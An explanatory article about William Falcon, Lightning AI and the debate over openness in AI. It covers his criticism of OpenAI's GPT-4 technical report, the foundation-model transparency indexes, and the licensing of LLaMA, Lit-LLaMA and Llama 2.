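# William Falcon and Lightning AI on open source and secrecy in AI

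## Who is William Falcon, and what can be open or secret in an AI model?

William Falcon is an AI researcher and the founder and chief executive of Lightning AI, a company that sells tools for building AI models. He also wrote PyTorch Lightning, a free software library for training neural networks. In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, Falcon criticised the company for presenting the accompanying 98-page document as research without disclosing how it built the model. He has since argued that AI models should be open source, and that governments should regulate what people do with models rather than the models themselves.

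"Open" can mean several things in that argument, because a language model has many parts and its developer can publish or withhold most of them separately. Falcon, like most people in the field, uses the word loosely.

### From research code to company

Falcon began his PhD at New York University in September 2018, according to his personal website, *AI for Impact*. His advisers were Kyunghyun Cho and Yann LeCun. Cho co-wrote the early work on attention, the mechanism central to today's language models, and LeCun, a neural-network pioneer, had founded Facebook's AI research lab. Falcon joined that lab as a PhD intern in May 2019. He never returned to finish the doctorate and describes himself as on leave from it.

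In a podcast from the summer of 2022, Weights & Biases' *Will Falcon — Making Lightning the Apple of ML*, Falcon said that the software began around 2015, when he was still an undergraduate, as private research code that let him try ideas quickly without rewriting everything each time. He published it in 2019, and Facebook's product teams were the first to adopt it. By his account, he left their messages unread for four months, and then asked why anyone would want to use a PhD project.

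That December he presented the library at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, as an aid to reproducibility. A result is reproducible if outsiders can repeat it from the published method, code and data. He left Facebook the same month and started a company in January 2020. It launched publicly as Grid.ai that October with $18.6 million from investors, and in June 2022 it renamed itself Lightning AI and raised another $40 million. By February 2026 it had merged with Voltage Park, which runs data centres.

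Falcon traces his views to this background. "Our values are rooted in open source and academia," he said in the GPT-4 interview, VentureBeat's *Lightning AI CEO slams OpenAI's GPT-4 paper as masquerading as research*, and he held up LeCun's lab as the model. He also said of his own company that "everything we've done is open-source", which was too strong. SiliconANGLE's *Lightning AI raises $40M in funding to streamline AI development projects* (2022) described a firm that sells a commercial version of the free library, and Falcon had told Weights & Biases less than a year earlier that one team worked on the open-source code while other people built the closed-source products. Customers who ran the software on their own machines used the free part, while those who ran it on Lightning's cloud also used proprietary code.

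He also has a commercial reason to favor open models, since anyone who downloads one needs tools and hardware to adapt and run it, and Lightning AI sells both. That doesn't make his arguments wrong.

### What PyTorch Lightning does, and what it needs from other people

Training a neural network is a loop. The program feeds the network a batch of examples, measures the error in its output, calculates how to adjust each of the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce that error, makes the adjustments and starts again. These numbers, called weights, hold whatever the network has learned by the end of training. PyTorch, a free library developed at Facebook, provides the basic components for this process. The researcher still has to write a lot of supporting code to move data onto the chips, split the work between several chips and save progress in case of a crash.

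PyTorch Lightning separates research code from the engineering code needed to run it. The researcher defines the network, the error measure and the update rule in a LightningModule, then passes it to a Trainer, which runs the training loop and manages the hardware. The same module can run on a laptop or a cluster. Falcon told the Super Data Science Podcast's *From PhD Side Project to $500M ARR* (2026) that when he arrived at Facebook, people classed 99% of training jobs as single-chip jobs. He said this was because using more chips was difficult, not because people preferred to use one. Once he rolled out the library, he said, teams began to train on many chips at once.

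Falcon's library, PyTorch Lightning, depends on other people's openness. He built early versions on the free frameworks Theano and TensorFlow before settling on PyTorch, and borrowed ideas from two others, Keras and scikit-learn. The methods that researchers run in the library come mostly from published papers, and someone has to be able to rebuild the methods from those papers.

One of Falcon's own papers shows how hard that is. In *A Framework For Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning And Designing A New Approach*, Falcon and Cho (2020) compared three leading methods for teaching a network about images without human labels. All three train the network to match altered views of the same photograph and to tell apart views of different photographs. Earlier papers had tested their methods under different conditions, so Falcon and Cho rewrote all three in PyTorch Lightning and ran them under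 one protocol.

Falcon and Cho came close to the published results on small images but fell short on large ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images, their version of a method called AMDIM reached 92.1% accuracy, against a published 93.1%. On ImageNet, a far bigger collection, it reached 60.1%, against the latest published figure of 68.1%. Another method, CPC, reached 54.8% on ImageNet, against a published 64.0%. Falcon and Cho credited their success with AMDIM to its open code and with CPC to helpful conversations with the researchers who created it. They blamed the ImageNet gap on a lack of computing power to search for the best settings, even though they ran 32 high-end chips for more than three weeks on CPC alone. They then released all their code.

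Even with cooperative authors and published methods, reproduction was partial and expensive. When Falcon complains that nobody can validate a result, he is asking for a fair chance to try, not a guarantee that any reader with a laptop will succeed.

The paper also helps to explain a view he later pressed on OpenAI. Falcon and Cho concluded that the choice of network hardly mattered so long as it was wide enough, and that good results came largely from how one crops, recolours and otherwise alters the training images. By 2022 Falcon had summarised this as "it's about the data", and in 2023 he advised AI companies to guard their data and worry less about keeping models closed. That advice doesn't follow directly from the paper's finding, because anyone can copy a published technique for altering images, even if a company keeps its dataset private.

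The title page also has the words "Technical Report", the label OpenAI later used for its GPT-4 document. No fixed rule governs what a technical report must disclose.

### The parts of a language model

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment from an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data to suit the model to a task or make it more useful in general. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones those people prefer, typically using a second model trained to predict their choices. "Post-training" refers to all training after pretraining.

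A developer can disclose, or keep back, each of the following.

| Part | What it is | What an outsider gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | The layout of the network and the number of weights | Can build an untrained copy and estimate what it costs to run |
| Training code | The programs that carried out the training | Can look for errors and rerun the procedure on other data |
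| Training method | The recipe: the stages, their order, the settings, the use of human feedback | Can imitate the approach with fresh code |
| Data | The text, and the human judgements, that shaped the model | Can audit it for private, copyrighted or skewed material; needs it for exact reproduction |
| Compute | The chips and the time they ran | Can work out the cost and judge whether a repeat is affordable |
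| Weights | The numbers the model learned | Can run the model privately, probe it and modify it by fine-tuning |
| Evaluation results | Scores on tests | Can compare the developer's claims with those for other models |
| Licence | The legal terms attached to any of the above | Knows which uses the owner permits |

According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), the Model Openness Framework, a grading scheme from 2024, divides models more finely, into 17 components. It sorts models into three classes: Open Model, Open Tooling and Open Science. A model's class depends on how many components its developer has released and whether each is under an open licence.

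The weights are the most useful single item for most people, but also the easiest to overrate. Anyone with the weights, the architecture needed to load them and suitable hardware has a working model and can retrain it for new purposes, but can't work out from it how the model was made. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), access to weights is the key to repurposing a model, but nobody can rebuild one from scratch without the training code and data. An outsider with the full training recipe but no weights can try to reproduce the model, but has to pay for the training.

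Open weights allow only part of an audit. A tester who has them can try any question on the model, as often as she likes, without the owner's permission. But she can't tell from the weights alone whose books the developer used. Similarly, an outsider who has only a model's test scores can't rule out that benchmark questions slipped into the training data, which would make the scores too high because the model had already seen the questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this problem in its glossary as data contamination.

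Yet companies tend to publish scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades major developers on how much they disclose, found that they usually report evaluations of capabilities and risks but say much less about their methods, reproducibility, or overlap between training and test material. The average grade fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. By this measure, the secrecy that Falcon criticized in 2023 has become more common, though an average can't show what any one company did.

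### Three complaints that sound alike

People who object that a model isn't open may mean that they can't download it. A closed model runs on computers that its owner controls, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. They can send it questions and study the replies, but the owner can alter the model, raise the price or cut them off. A developer can resolve this complaint by releasing the weights, which makes the model open-weight even if the developer withholds details of its data, code or training.

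Or they may mean that the developer hasn't described how it made the model. The developer can fix that by publishing a document, along with code and data if the aim is reproduction, and can still keep the weights private. Falcon's criticism of the GPT-4 report was mostly about this kind of secrecy. He accepted that OpenAI was entitled to stop competitors from copying it.

Others have downloaded the weights but object to the licence, which may forbid commercial use or exclude certain users. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) calls marketing such models as open source "openwashing". Lightning AI ran into licence trouble with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 and responded with Lit-LLaMA, its own version of the code under a permissive licence, which allows reuse even in closed products with few conditions. A company with lawyers will obey a licence or not use the model,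 but someone intent on misuse will ignore the terms. For that reason, *Beyond the Binary* treats the availability of weights as a more pressing concern for governments than legal restrictions.

Releases vary in which of these parts they include. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose makers released the weights and training methods but not the data. It falls in the lowest class of the Model Openness Framework. Meta released the weights and architecture of Llama 2, but neither the European Union nor the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, recognises it as open source. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has published models with all the main parts. In October 2026, the developer Reflection AI released the weights and post-training recipes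 of its model Beam, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*. The recipes are a real disclosure, but they leave out pretraining, where a model acquires most of its knowledge.

The Open Source Initiative defines open-source AI more strictly than everyday usage does. Its definition requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, but it lets a developer supply "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data instead of the full training set. A model can therefore meet the definition while outsiders lack the exact data they would need to repeat its training. Smith and colleagues report a continuing dispute over this exception, since some people regard data as the equivalent of source code while others point to privacy, consent and copyright.

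### The dated record

Falcon's public record on these questions consists of only a few interviews, some press comments, and posts from his company that are not always in his own words.

- September 2020: the paper by Falcon and Cho, which shows how he treated other people's methods and his own code before he had a product to sell.
- Summer 2022: the Weights & Biases podcast, in which he describes the origins of the library and the split between open and closed work at his company. The transcript comes from a third-party service and contains errors.
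- 15 March 2023: the VentureBeat interview about GPT-4, his fullest statement on secrecy. The outlet edited and condensed it.
- 2023: Lit-LLaMA, a company release and so evidence of what Lightning AI did, not of what Falcon personally thinks.
- 10 February 2026: the Super Data Science Podcast, mostly about the merger and the company's products. The host, Jon Krohn, disclosed on air that he holds a fellowship at Lightning AI.

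## What did Falcon object to in the GPT-4 technical report?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is 98 pages long, mostly about what the model can do and how the company tried to make it safe. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, compared with around the 10th for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also reported poor results, such as GPT-4's ranking below the 5th percentile in the programming contest Codeforces.

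OpenAI also described how it accounted for test questions the model had already seen in training. For each exam, it ran a second version without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. It excluded one benchmark, BIG-bench, after finding that parts of it had accidentally been included in the training data. It also disclosed training GPT-4 on some of the training problems from GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems on which the model scored 92.0%.

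The part of the report most like ordinary research describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and it tends to fall smoothly as training compute increases. OpenAI trained a series of small models, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve $L(C) = aC^b + c$ to their losses. Here $C$ is compute and $c$ is the loss that would remain however much compute was added. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, OpenAI used the curve to forecast its final loss, and the forecast was accurate. But the plot's horizontal axis sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can see that the method worked but can't tell how much compute GPT-4 used.

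OpenAI disclosed very little about its method. It said that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, and that it pretrained the model on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned it with RLHF. It declined to give further details of the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It promised to share more with some third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

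### Falcon's argument

VentureBeat asked Falcon to explain a meme he had posted about the report. He objected that OpenAI had written something that felt like a paper but gave readers no way to validate its benchmarks. "When you try to masquerade as research, that's the problem," he said. He argued that a company can announce that its product is ten times faster than another without misleading anyone, because people take such claims with a grain of salt. Academic papers, he said, let readers validate benchmarks because researchers compare their work with public baselines, state what data they used and usually post code.

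Falcon didn't object to the secrecy itself. He called it "totally fair" that OpenAI didn't want others to keep copying its models, and he thought many of the people complaining online were competitors upset that they couldn't copy them.

Falcon didn't think OpenAI had always behaved this way. He said it hadn't passed off ChatGPT or the image generator DALL-E as research. Its earlier work "wasn't fully replicable", but people who knew what they were doing could work out how to reproduce the results. He thought ChatGPT hadn't needed a paper because RLHF was already a known technique, and he said Anthropic had managed to replicate many of OpenAI's results because it knew the methods. In his view, GPT-4 was different because it used something nobody outside OpenAI could identify. He guessed that this was an unpublished variant of RLHF, though he said it might be the data. Whatever it was, he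 didn't know whether it worked any better.

Falcon's standard for a paper was modest. He compared Google's publications to a restaurant recipe that perhaps four people in the world could follow, and he found that acceptable because those four could try it.

Falcon said OpenAI had set a "bad precedent" for founders from outside academia who were starting AI companies, by showing them that they didn't have to tell anyone what they were doing. He was also sure the model would go wrong, and said outside researchers wouldn't know enough to suggest a fix when it did. He compared this to a bank that no regulator supervises.

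These worries don't depend on Falcon's charge that OpenAI was masquerading as a research lab. OpenAI could have met that charge, his main complaint, by publishing less, but this would have made the consequences he feared more likely. If it had put the same scores in a two-page product announcement, it would have done nothing wrong by the standard he applied to ChatGPT. Start-ups would still have had the same example of secrecy to follow, and researchers would have had even less to work with.

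Falcon also wrongly said that Stable Diffusion had come from OpenAI and that Stability AI had then replicated it, as an example of how quickly others copied OpenAI. Stability AI is the company behind Stable Diffusion, which competes with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, as Mollman (2023) explained two days later in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*. Falcon presumably meant DALL-E, and his point about copying still holds.

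### How well the charge fits

Falcon exaggerated when he said of the report, "They describe literally nothing in there." It names the Transformer and RLHF, and it describes one of OpenAI's additions to RLHF in enough detail for another lab to try it. A copy of GPT-4 receives a user's request, the model's answer and a human-written rubric, and sorts the answer into a category, such as a clear refusal, a rambling refusal, harmful content or a safe reply. Training then rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

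That technique governs when the model refuses, but Falcon was asking what made GPT-4 better. The report has some evidence against his first guess. OpenAI found that the model did about as well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before RLHF as after it. This suggests that the exam scores came mostly from pretraining, that is, from some mix of data, size and compute, so his second guess, the data, is more plausible.

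Falcon's claim that there was "no way to validate" the benchmarks also went too far. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could give it public test questions and count the right answers, and OpenAI released Evals, its software for running such tests, as open source. This check is limited because OpenAI ran the standard academic benchmarks on the model before RLHF, while customers used the fine-tuned version. More importantly, it can't rule out contamination, because only someone with the training data can repeat OpenAI's search for test questions in it. Falcon was right about that, and it makes a score of 86.4% harder to interpret.

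OpenAI had already withheld the weights of GPT-3 in 2020, offering access through a programming interface. With GPT-4, it also published less about how the model was built. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) lists GPT-2 at 1.5 billion weights and GPT-3 at 175 billion, but for GPT-4 it has only the outline that OpenAI gave. Outsiders had also built approximate copies of the text collections behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and could search them for objectionable material. Falcon's contrast with OpenAI's earlier work therefore holds up if it is about disclosing how models were built, not about giving access to them.

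Falcon's word "masquerade" is harder to defend, because OpenAI announced the omissions near the start of the report, under a heading about its scope and limitations. Still, Falcon wasn't alone in finding the format misleading. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic AI, pointed out that the report used the NeurIPS conference template, although OpenAI had posted it on its own site and listed itself as the author. According to Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, objected even to the words "technical report" because he found no technical details in it. No rule sets out what a technical report must contain, so OpenAI broke at most a custom.

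### OpenAI's answer

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision in an interview with The Verge (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). OpenAI had listed competition and safety side by side, but Sutskever put competition first. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build, and many other companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change once models became capable enough to cause great harm easily. He gave Fortune (2023) the same ranking.

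Sutskever said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle any intellectual task a person can) was going to be extremely powerful, then open-sourcing it was a bad idea, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years. He regarded training data as technology, and OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of weights. When Vincent asked whether the company could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material, Sutskever didn't reply.

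Little of this answers Falcon's complaint. He had already granted that OpenAI could protect itself from competitors, and Sutskever gave no reason for presenting the result as a paper. The remark about open-sourcing also addresses a bigger demand than Falcon had made, since publishing a model's size and an outline of its training doesn't give anyone a working copy. Sutskever could fairly have replied that these details are just what a well-funded rival needs, and Falcon's own example of Anthropic would have supported him.

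Sutskever came closest to Falcon's concerns when he conceded that there was "merit" in the idea that open models help people develop safeguards, because more people would study them. He said OpenAI had given some academic and research institutions access for that purpose. This helps with finding faults, but OpenAI still decides who gets access.

### What the other critics wanted

Schmidt cared most about the training data. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023), a thread he first posted on the day of the release, he argued that data shapes a model's biases, and that people need to know those biases to decide where not to use it. He told The Verge that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car trained without experience of snow. In the thread, he gave the example of GPT-2, for which OpenAI had selected web pages that Reddit users had upvoted links to. OpenAI then used that collection as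 a standard for filtering GPT-3's data. Schmidt's company had mapped the public recreations of both collections and easily found awful material, but nobody outside OpenAI could begin to do the same for GPT-4.

He also suspected a legal motive for the secrecy. Artists were suing Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a public dataset that people could search for their own pictures. Writers could not search GPT-4's training data for their own work.

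Schmidt's demand conflicts with Falcon's advice, given the same week, that companies should guard their data. A report that explained the method but kept the dataset private would have suited Falcon, but it would not have given Schmidt what he asked for.

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, replied to Sutskever's defence by saying that OpenAI wasn't doing anything that others with the resources couldn't do, and was just protecting its place in the market. Falcon saw the same motive and thought it legitimate. If Riedl is right that any rich company can build the same model, the safety argument for secrecy is weaker, because secrecy prevents little harm. Riedl's remark is also hard to reconcile with Falcon's idea of a secret ingredient.

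Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts and distributes open models, had a view closer to Falcon's. She told Vice that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results she couldn't verify or replicate. But she also wanted to know how many hours people had spent rating and labelling text for GPT-4 and what emissions its training had caused, and Falcon mentioned neither. Walid Magdy of the Alan Turing Institute, like Falcon, complained about the label. He told OpenAI that he didn't mind the secrecy if the company would change its name.

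Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details but objected to a company making such decisions alone. She wanted independent third parties to help scrutinise the risks, which wouldn't require OpenAI to publish those details.

### Did other companies follow?

Kambhampati, like Falcon, expected others to copy OpenAI. The best record of what happened is the annual transparency index led from Stanford University, which began that October. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about their disclosures. Its opening example of opacity is the passage in the GPT-4 report where OpenAI withholds details. Even so, a company can do fairly well on this index while disclosing little about how it built its model. OpenAI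 came third, with 48 points against an average of 37. It earned full marks for describing GPT-4's capabilities and 80% for its usage policy, but only 20% on data and 14% on compute.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |

The table's sharp rise over one year and the sharp fall that followed partly reflect changes in the test and in how companies took part. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found improvement in every domain, but companies had by then begun filing reports for the index, and much of the gain came from facts they first disclosed there. The researchers rewrote the test for the 2025 edition, keeping only nine of the 100 questions the same, adding 55 new ones and making several stricter. Stanford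 CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to file a report, down from 74%.

Rankings within a year are safer to compare. Among the six companies scored every time, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

Individual disclosures are even better evidence. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024, but named no supplier in 2025, when the index assessed its o3 model. The GPT-4 report that critics attacked in 2023 included a system card, covering risks and safeguards, that explained how OpenAI enforced its usage rules with automated filters, human reviewers, warnings and bans. The system card for o3 has much less on this. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4, and Google was late with both a technical report and a model card for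 Gemini 2.5, as the index team noted in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

Companies now also defend withholding information with reasons OpenAI gave in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* quotes Google as saying that it doesn't give compute figures because competitors could learn about its approach and bad actors could use the numbers to reverse-engineer it. Anthropic answered 27 of the index's 100 questions by saying that the information was proprietary.

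The 2025 results are poor by Falcon's own test, which is whether outsiders can check the benchmarks. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability scores, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to rerun the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which OpenAI had at least addressed exam by exam for GPT-4. Releasing weights isn't enough either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for.

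*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) takes a kinder view of the precedent, crediting OpenAI with setting an example by publishing benchmark results, safety disclosures and plain statements of the model's limits together. Both views can be true, because the GPT-4 report disclosed much more about risks and safeguards than about compute. The pattern was roughly the same in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 60% on disclosing risks, 80% on safeguards and zero on compute.

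Falcon was right, then, about where the largest developers were heading, but it is much less clear whether OpenAI's example pushed them there. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests other pressures, such as copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to describe training data, and huge investments in computing, which companies may want to hide from rivals. These pressures didn't make every company secretive, since IBM scored 95 on the index.

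Falcon specifically feared start-ups without academic values, and the evidence on them is mixed. Midjourney scored 14 and Mistral 18, but Writer and AI21 Labs, also start-ups, scored 72 and 66. Averaging the individual scores gives about 40 for the seven start-ups and 41 for the six established firms, although the paper's text reports a wider gap. Scores differed far more by type of customer. The four developers that sold mainly to other businesses averaged 68, more than twice the average of those that served both businesses and consumers, perhaps because a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and asks more questions first.

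## How open does Falcon think a model has to be?

Falcon tends to give examples of openness rather than define it. When VentureBeat asked in March 2023 whether OpenAI had become more secretive than Google, Microsoft or Meta, he called Meta "the most open" and insisted that having worked there didn't bias him. He also praised LLaMA, a language model Meta had released a few weeks earlier, as a good example of academic values.

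LLaMA was only partly open. Meta published the code and let researchers request the weights, but it barred commercial use of the weights. Within weeks, Falcon's company was rewriting the code to avoid its licence.

### Lightning AI's rewrite

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta trained it on over a trillion tokens (words or word fragments), which was unusually many for models of those sizes. It performed as well as much larger models, and developers soon had it running on ordinary computers.

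Meta had released the code under the GPL, a copyleft licence. Most deep-learning software uses permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, and Lightning AI's *The Age of Personal AI* complained that mixing the two was contaminating projects with incompatible terms and "hindering innovation". The company therefore wrote its own version of the code, Lit-LLaMA, and released it under Apache 2.0. Ecosyste.ms' *Lit-LLaMA* dates the project's repository to 22 March 2023, a week after Falcon's interview.

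The project's README, the introductory page that accompanies the code, says that AI "should be fully open source and part of the collective knowledge". That is much stronger than anything Falcon had told VentureBeat, but the words are the company's. Lightning AI's *How to Contribute to Lit-GPT and Lit-LLaMA* credits a post on the reasons for the project to the company's chief technology officer, Luca Antiga.

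The README also claims that Lit-LLaMA solves the GPL problem "for good", though Lightning AI acknowledged that Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library already had a version of LLaMA without copyleft terms. The company considered readable code part of openness. It argued that another version was worth writing because Transformers is huge and hard to navigate, while Lit-LLaMA fits the model into a single short file.

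Antiga has a similarly practical view. He told a TechTarget podcast in 2024 that "the moment it's hackable is the moment people can build on top of it" (Ajao and Sutner, *The importance of open source in GenAI*). He expected open developers to keep their models small while closed developers competed by scaling up. That forecast soon proved wrong, since DeepSeek-R1, released with open weights in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters.

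### What the rewrite changed for a business

Suppose a software firm in spring 2023 wants to build LLaMA into a writing assistant that customers install on their own computers. The firm needs both the code and the weights.

If the firm builds Meta's code into its program and distributes the result, the GPL requires it to license the whole program under the GPL and make the source code available to its customers. The firm may still charge for the program, but any customer may modify it and pass it on, including to a competitor, so most firms with a closed product would refuse these terms. The obligation applies only when the program is distributed, so a firm that kept it on its own servers and let customers use it over the internet wouldn't have to release anything.

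The README leaves out that distinction when it says that any project using the code must also be under the GPL. Another version of the README, preserved in *open source llama* (2023), goes further and says the licence "prevents meaningful academic and commercial use". That is wrong, as the commercial success of Linux shows, though the GPL does make it hard to keep a product closed.

The firm can avoid the problem by using Lit-LLaMA. Copyright covers the code Meta wrote, not the mathematical design of the network, so Lightning AI could write new code for the same calculations. It started from nanoGPT, a small teaching program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. The new code gives the same numerical results as Meta's, so Meta's weights work in it. Under Apache 2.0, the firm can put this code in a closed product as long as it keeps the required notices.

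But the firm still can't sell its writing assistant with Meta's weights inside, because Meta licensed those separately and only for research. Fine-tuning the weights on the firm's own documents wouldn't help. Lightning AI told contributors in a guide that any model fine-tuned from Meta's weights would remain subject to LLaMA's licence. The same guide recommends Lit-LLaMA to businesses because Apache 2.0 permits commercial use, which could mislead readers who don't notice that Apache 2.0 covers only the code. That July, Hummel and Talcott (2023) warned companies in a legal alert, *Don't Be Lazy*, that many language models were licensed only for non-commercial use and that users could be liable for ignoring that restriction.

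The firm would need different weights. The OpenLLaMA project was releasing weights under the Apache 2.0 licence that worked in Lit-LLaMA. Lightning AI also pointed to GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, released under the same licence, which it called less capable but fully open source. Or the firm could train its own model from scratch, using a script Lightning AI supplied for training on RedPajama, an independent reconstruction of LLaMA's training data.

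Pretraining was far more expensive than running or fine-tuning a model. The smallest LLaMA needed about 26 gigabytes of graphics memory to run, or about 5 if the user stored its weights less precisely, and a user could fine-tune it on a single high-end gaming card. Pretraining it meant processing a trillion tokens. Lightning AI could remove the restriction on the code with a few weeks of programming, but to replace the weights, somebody had to pay for a large training run.

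### Llama 2 and the fight over the label

Meta removed most of the restriction on commercial use when it released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. The firm could now sell its writing assistant using Meta's weights. Meta called the model open source, but the licence had three unusual conditions.

The first restriction required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta could refuse. Robison (2023) noted in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* that this would apply to Snapchat, which had 750 million users, and probably to TikTok. The limit applied to user numbers in the month before the release, so a start-up that passed it later wouldn't be affected.

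Meta also banned the use of Llama 2 to improve any other large language model, which affected many more people than the limit on users. A small laboratory couldn't, for example, train its own model on answers written by Llama 2. The ban also mattered more to Lightning AI's customers, because they include people who train models. Finally, an acceptable use policy prohibited certain purposes.

The Open Source Initiative objected to the label in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*. Under its definition, an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. It said the limit on large companies broke the first rule and the use policy broke the second. The organisation accepted that Meta might want to hold back competitors, but said a licence that did so wasn't open source.

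The Open Source Initiative argued against restricting uses because nobody can predict which ones will turn out to be valuable. Linux, for example, ended up in medical devices and rockets. Meta's policy restricted uses involving controlled substances and critical infrastructure, where the Initiative thought a language model might do a lot of good. The Initiative objected even to requiring users to obey the law, because laws conflict between countries and some are unjust. Someone worried about misuse could reply that this reasoning would rule out banning any use, however harmful. The Initiative's position is easier to defend as a definition of "open source" than as advice on how to release a powerful model.

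The 2023 objection concerned only the licence. Fortune (2024) reported that Llama also failed the Initiative's separate definition of open-source AI, which followed in 2024. In *Case-in-Point*, a participant in the Initiative's online forum listed what Meta would have to do to pass a late draft of the definition, including changing the licence on the weights, releasing the code for training and data preparation, giving the web addresses of all the public data, and documenting the private data in detail.

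Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 wasn't fully open source but was far more open than other leading models of recent years. That comparison may be enough for a developer choosing a model, but the label "open source" can also have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models from obligations, and the software developer Simon Willison finds it credible that this is partly why Meta uses the term. He stresses that he isn't a lawyer, and he relied on an AI model to read the Act.

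Lightning AI followed common usage in calling Llama 2 open source. It replaced Lit-LLaMA with LitGPT, which now supports more than 20 models, and described it as a *Hackable implementation of state-of-the-art open-source LLMs*, with Llama 2 on the list. Llama 2 doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software, although the company's own code does.

Falcon doesn't seem to have commented publicly on Llama 2's licence. An episode of the podcast he hosts with Antiga covered licences for language models, but Lightning AI (2023) released it on 8 May, ten weeks before Llama 2 came out. In 2024 he said he found it sad when companies used open source "as a distribution mechanism for business reasons" instead of wanting to give something back. An analyst had told Robison that Meta was releasing Llama 2 to become the default provider and make it harder for Google and OpenAI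 to compete on price. Falcon's remark seems to fit that account, though he didn't apply it to Meta.

### Should developers reveal their data?

On training data, Falcon has taken three positions in little more than two years.

In March 2023, Falcon advised companies to guard their data. He noted, without objecting, that OpenAI already did this by not saying what it trained on.

By February 2024 Falcon was arguing that companies should be open about their data. He had proposed the topic, according to the host of Stack Overflow's *The creator of PyTorch Lightning on the AI hype cycle*. His main reason was liability. If a bank builds its systems on an open model and a court later finds that the developer scraped material it had no right to use, the bank could lose the model and might be liable as well. Falcon said he knew many large companies that refused to use open models for this reason, although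 a start-up might take the risk.

He doubted that fine-tuning would get the bank out of trouble, because the original data would still be "embedded in the weights", but he called this an unsettled legal question. He was also sceptical of developers' promises to cover their customers' legal costs. He suggested that a big company could make the promise through a subsidiary and let the subsidiary go bankrupt.

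His other reason was bias. If more people could see what went into a model, researchers could tell the developer how to select the data better.

Falcon also gave an example from his doctoral research of how much depends on small details. He had used thousands of chips to search for the best settings for a model that learned from images. The values he found for adjusting the images' colours were exactly those Google had published for a rival method, SimCLR. He offered this as evidence that data matters more than models. It supports publishing methods at least as well, since anyone who read Google's paper could have copied the values without the search.

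In an interview that DataCamp, an online training company, published in May 2025, Falcon said models should be open source, but that developers wouldn't publish their data because they feared lawsuits. He called open weights and architecture without the data "pretty good".

If anything, Falcon was asking for more openness in 2025 than in 2023, when he thought OpenAI was entitled to keep its model to itself. But he had retreated from his position in 2024, when he wanted disclosure because of lawsuits, so that customers would know what they were taking on. By 2025 he was citing lawsuits to explain why customers wouldn't get that disclosure. The developer's fear of being sued does not make the bank in his earlier argument any safer.

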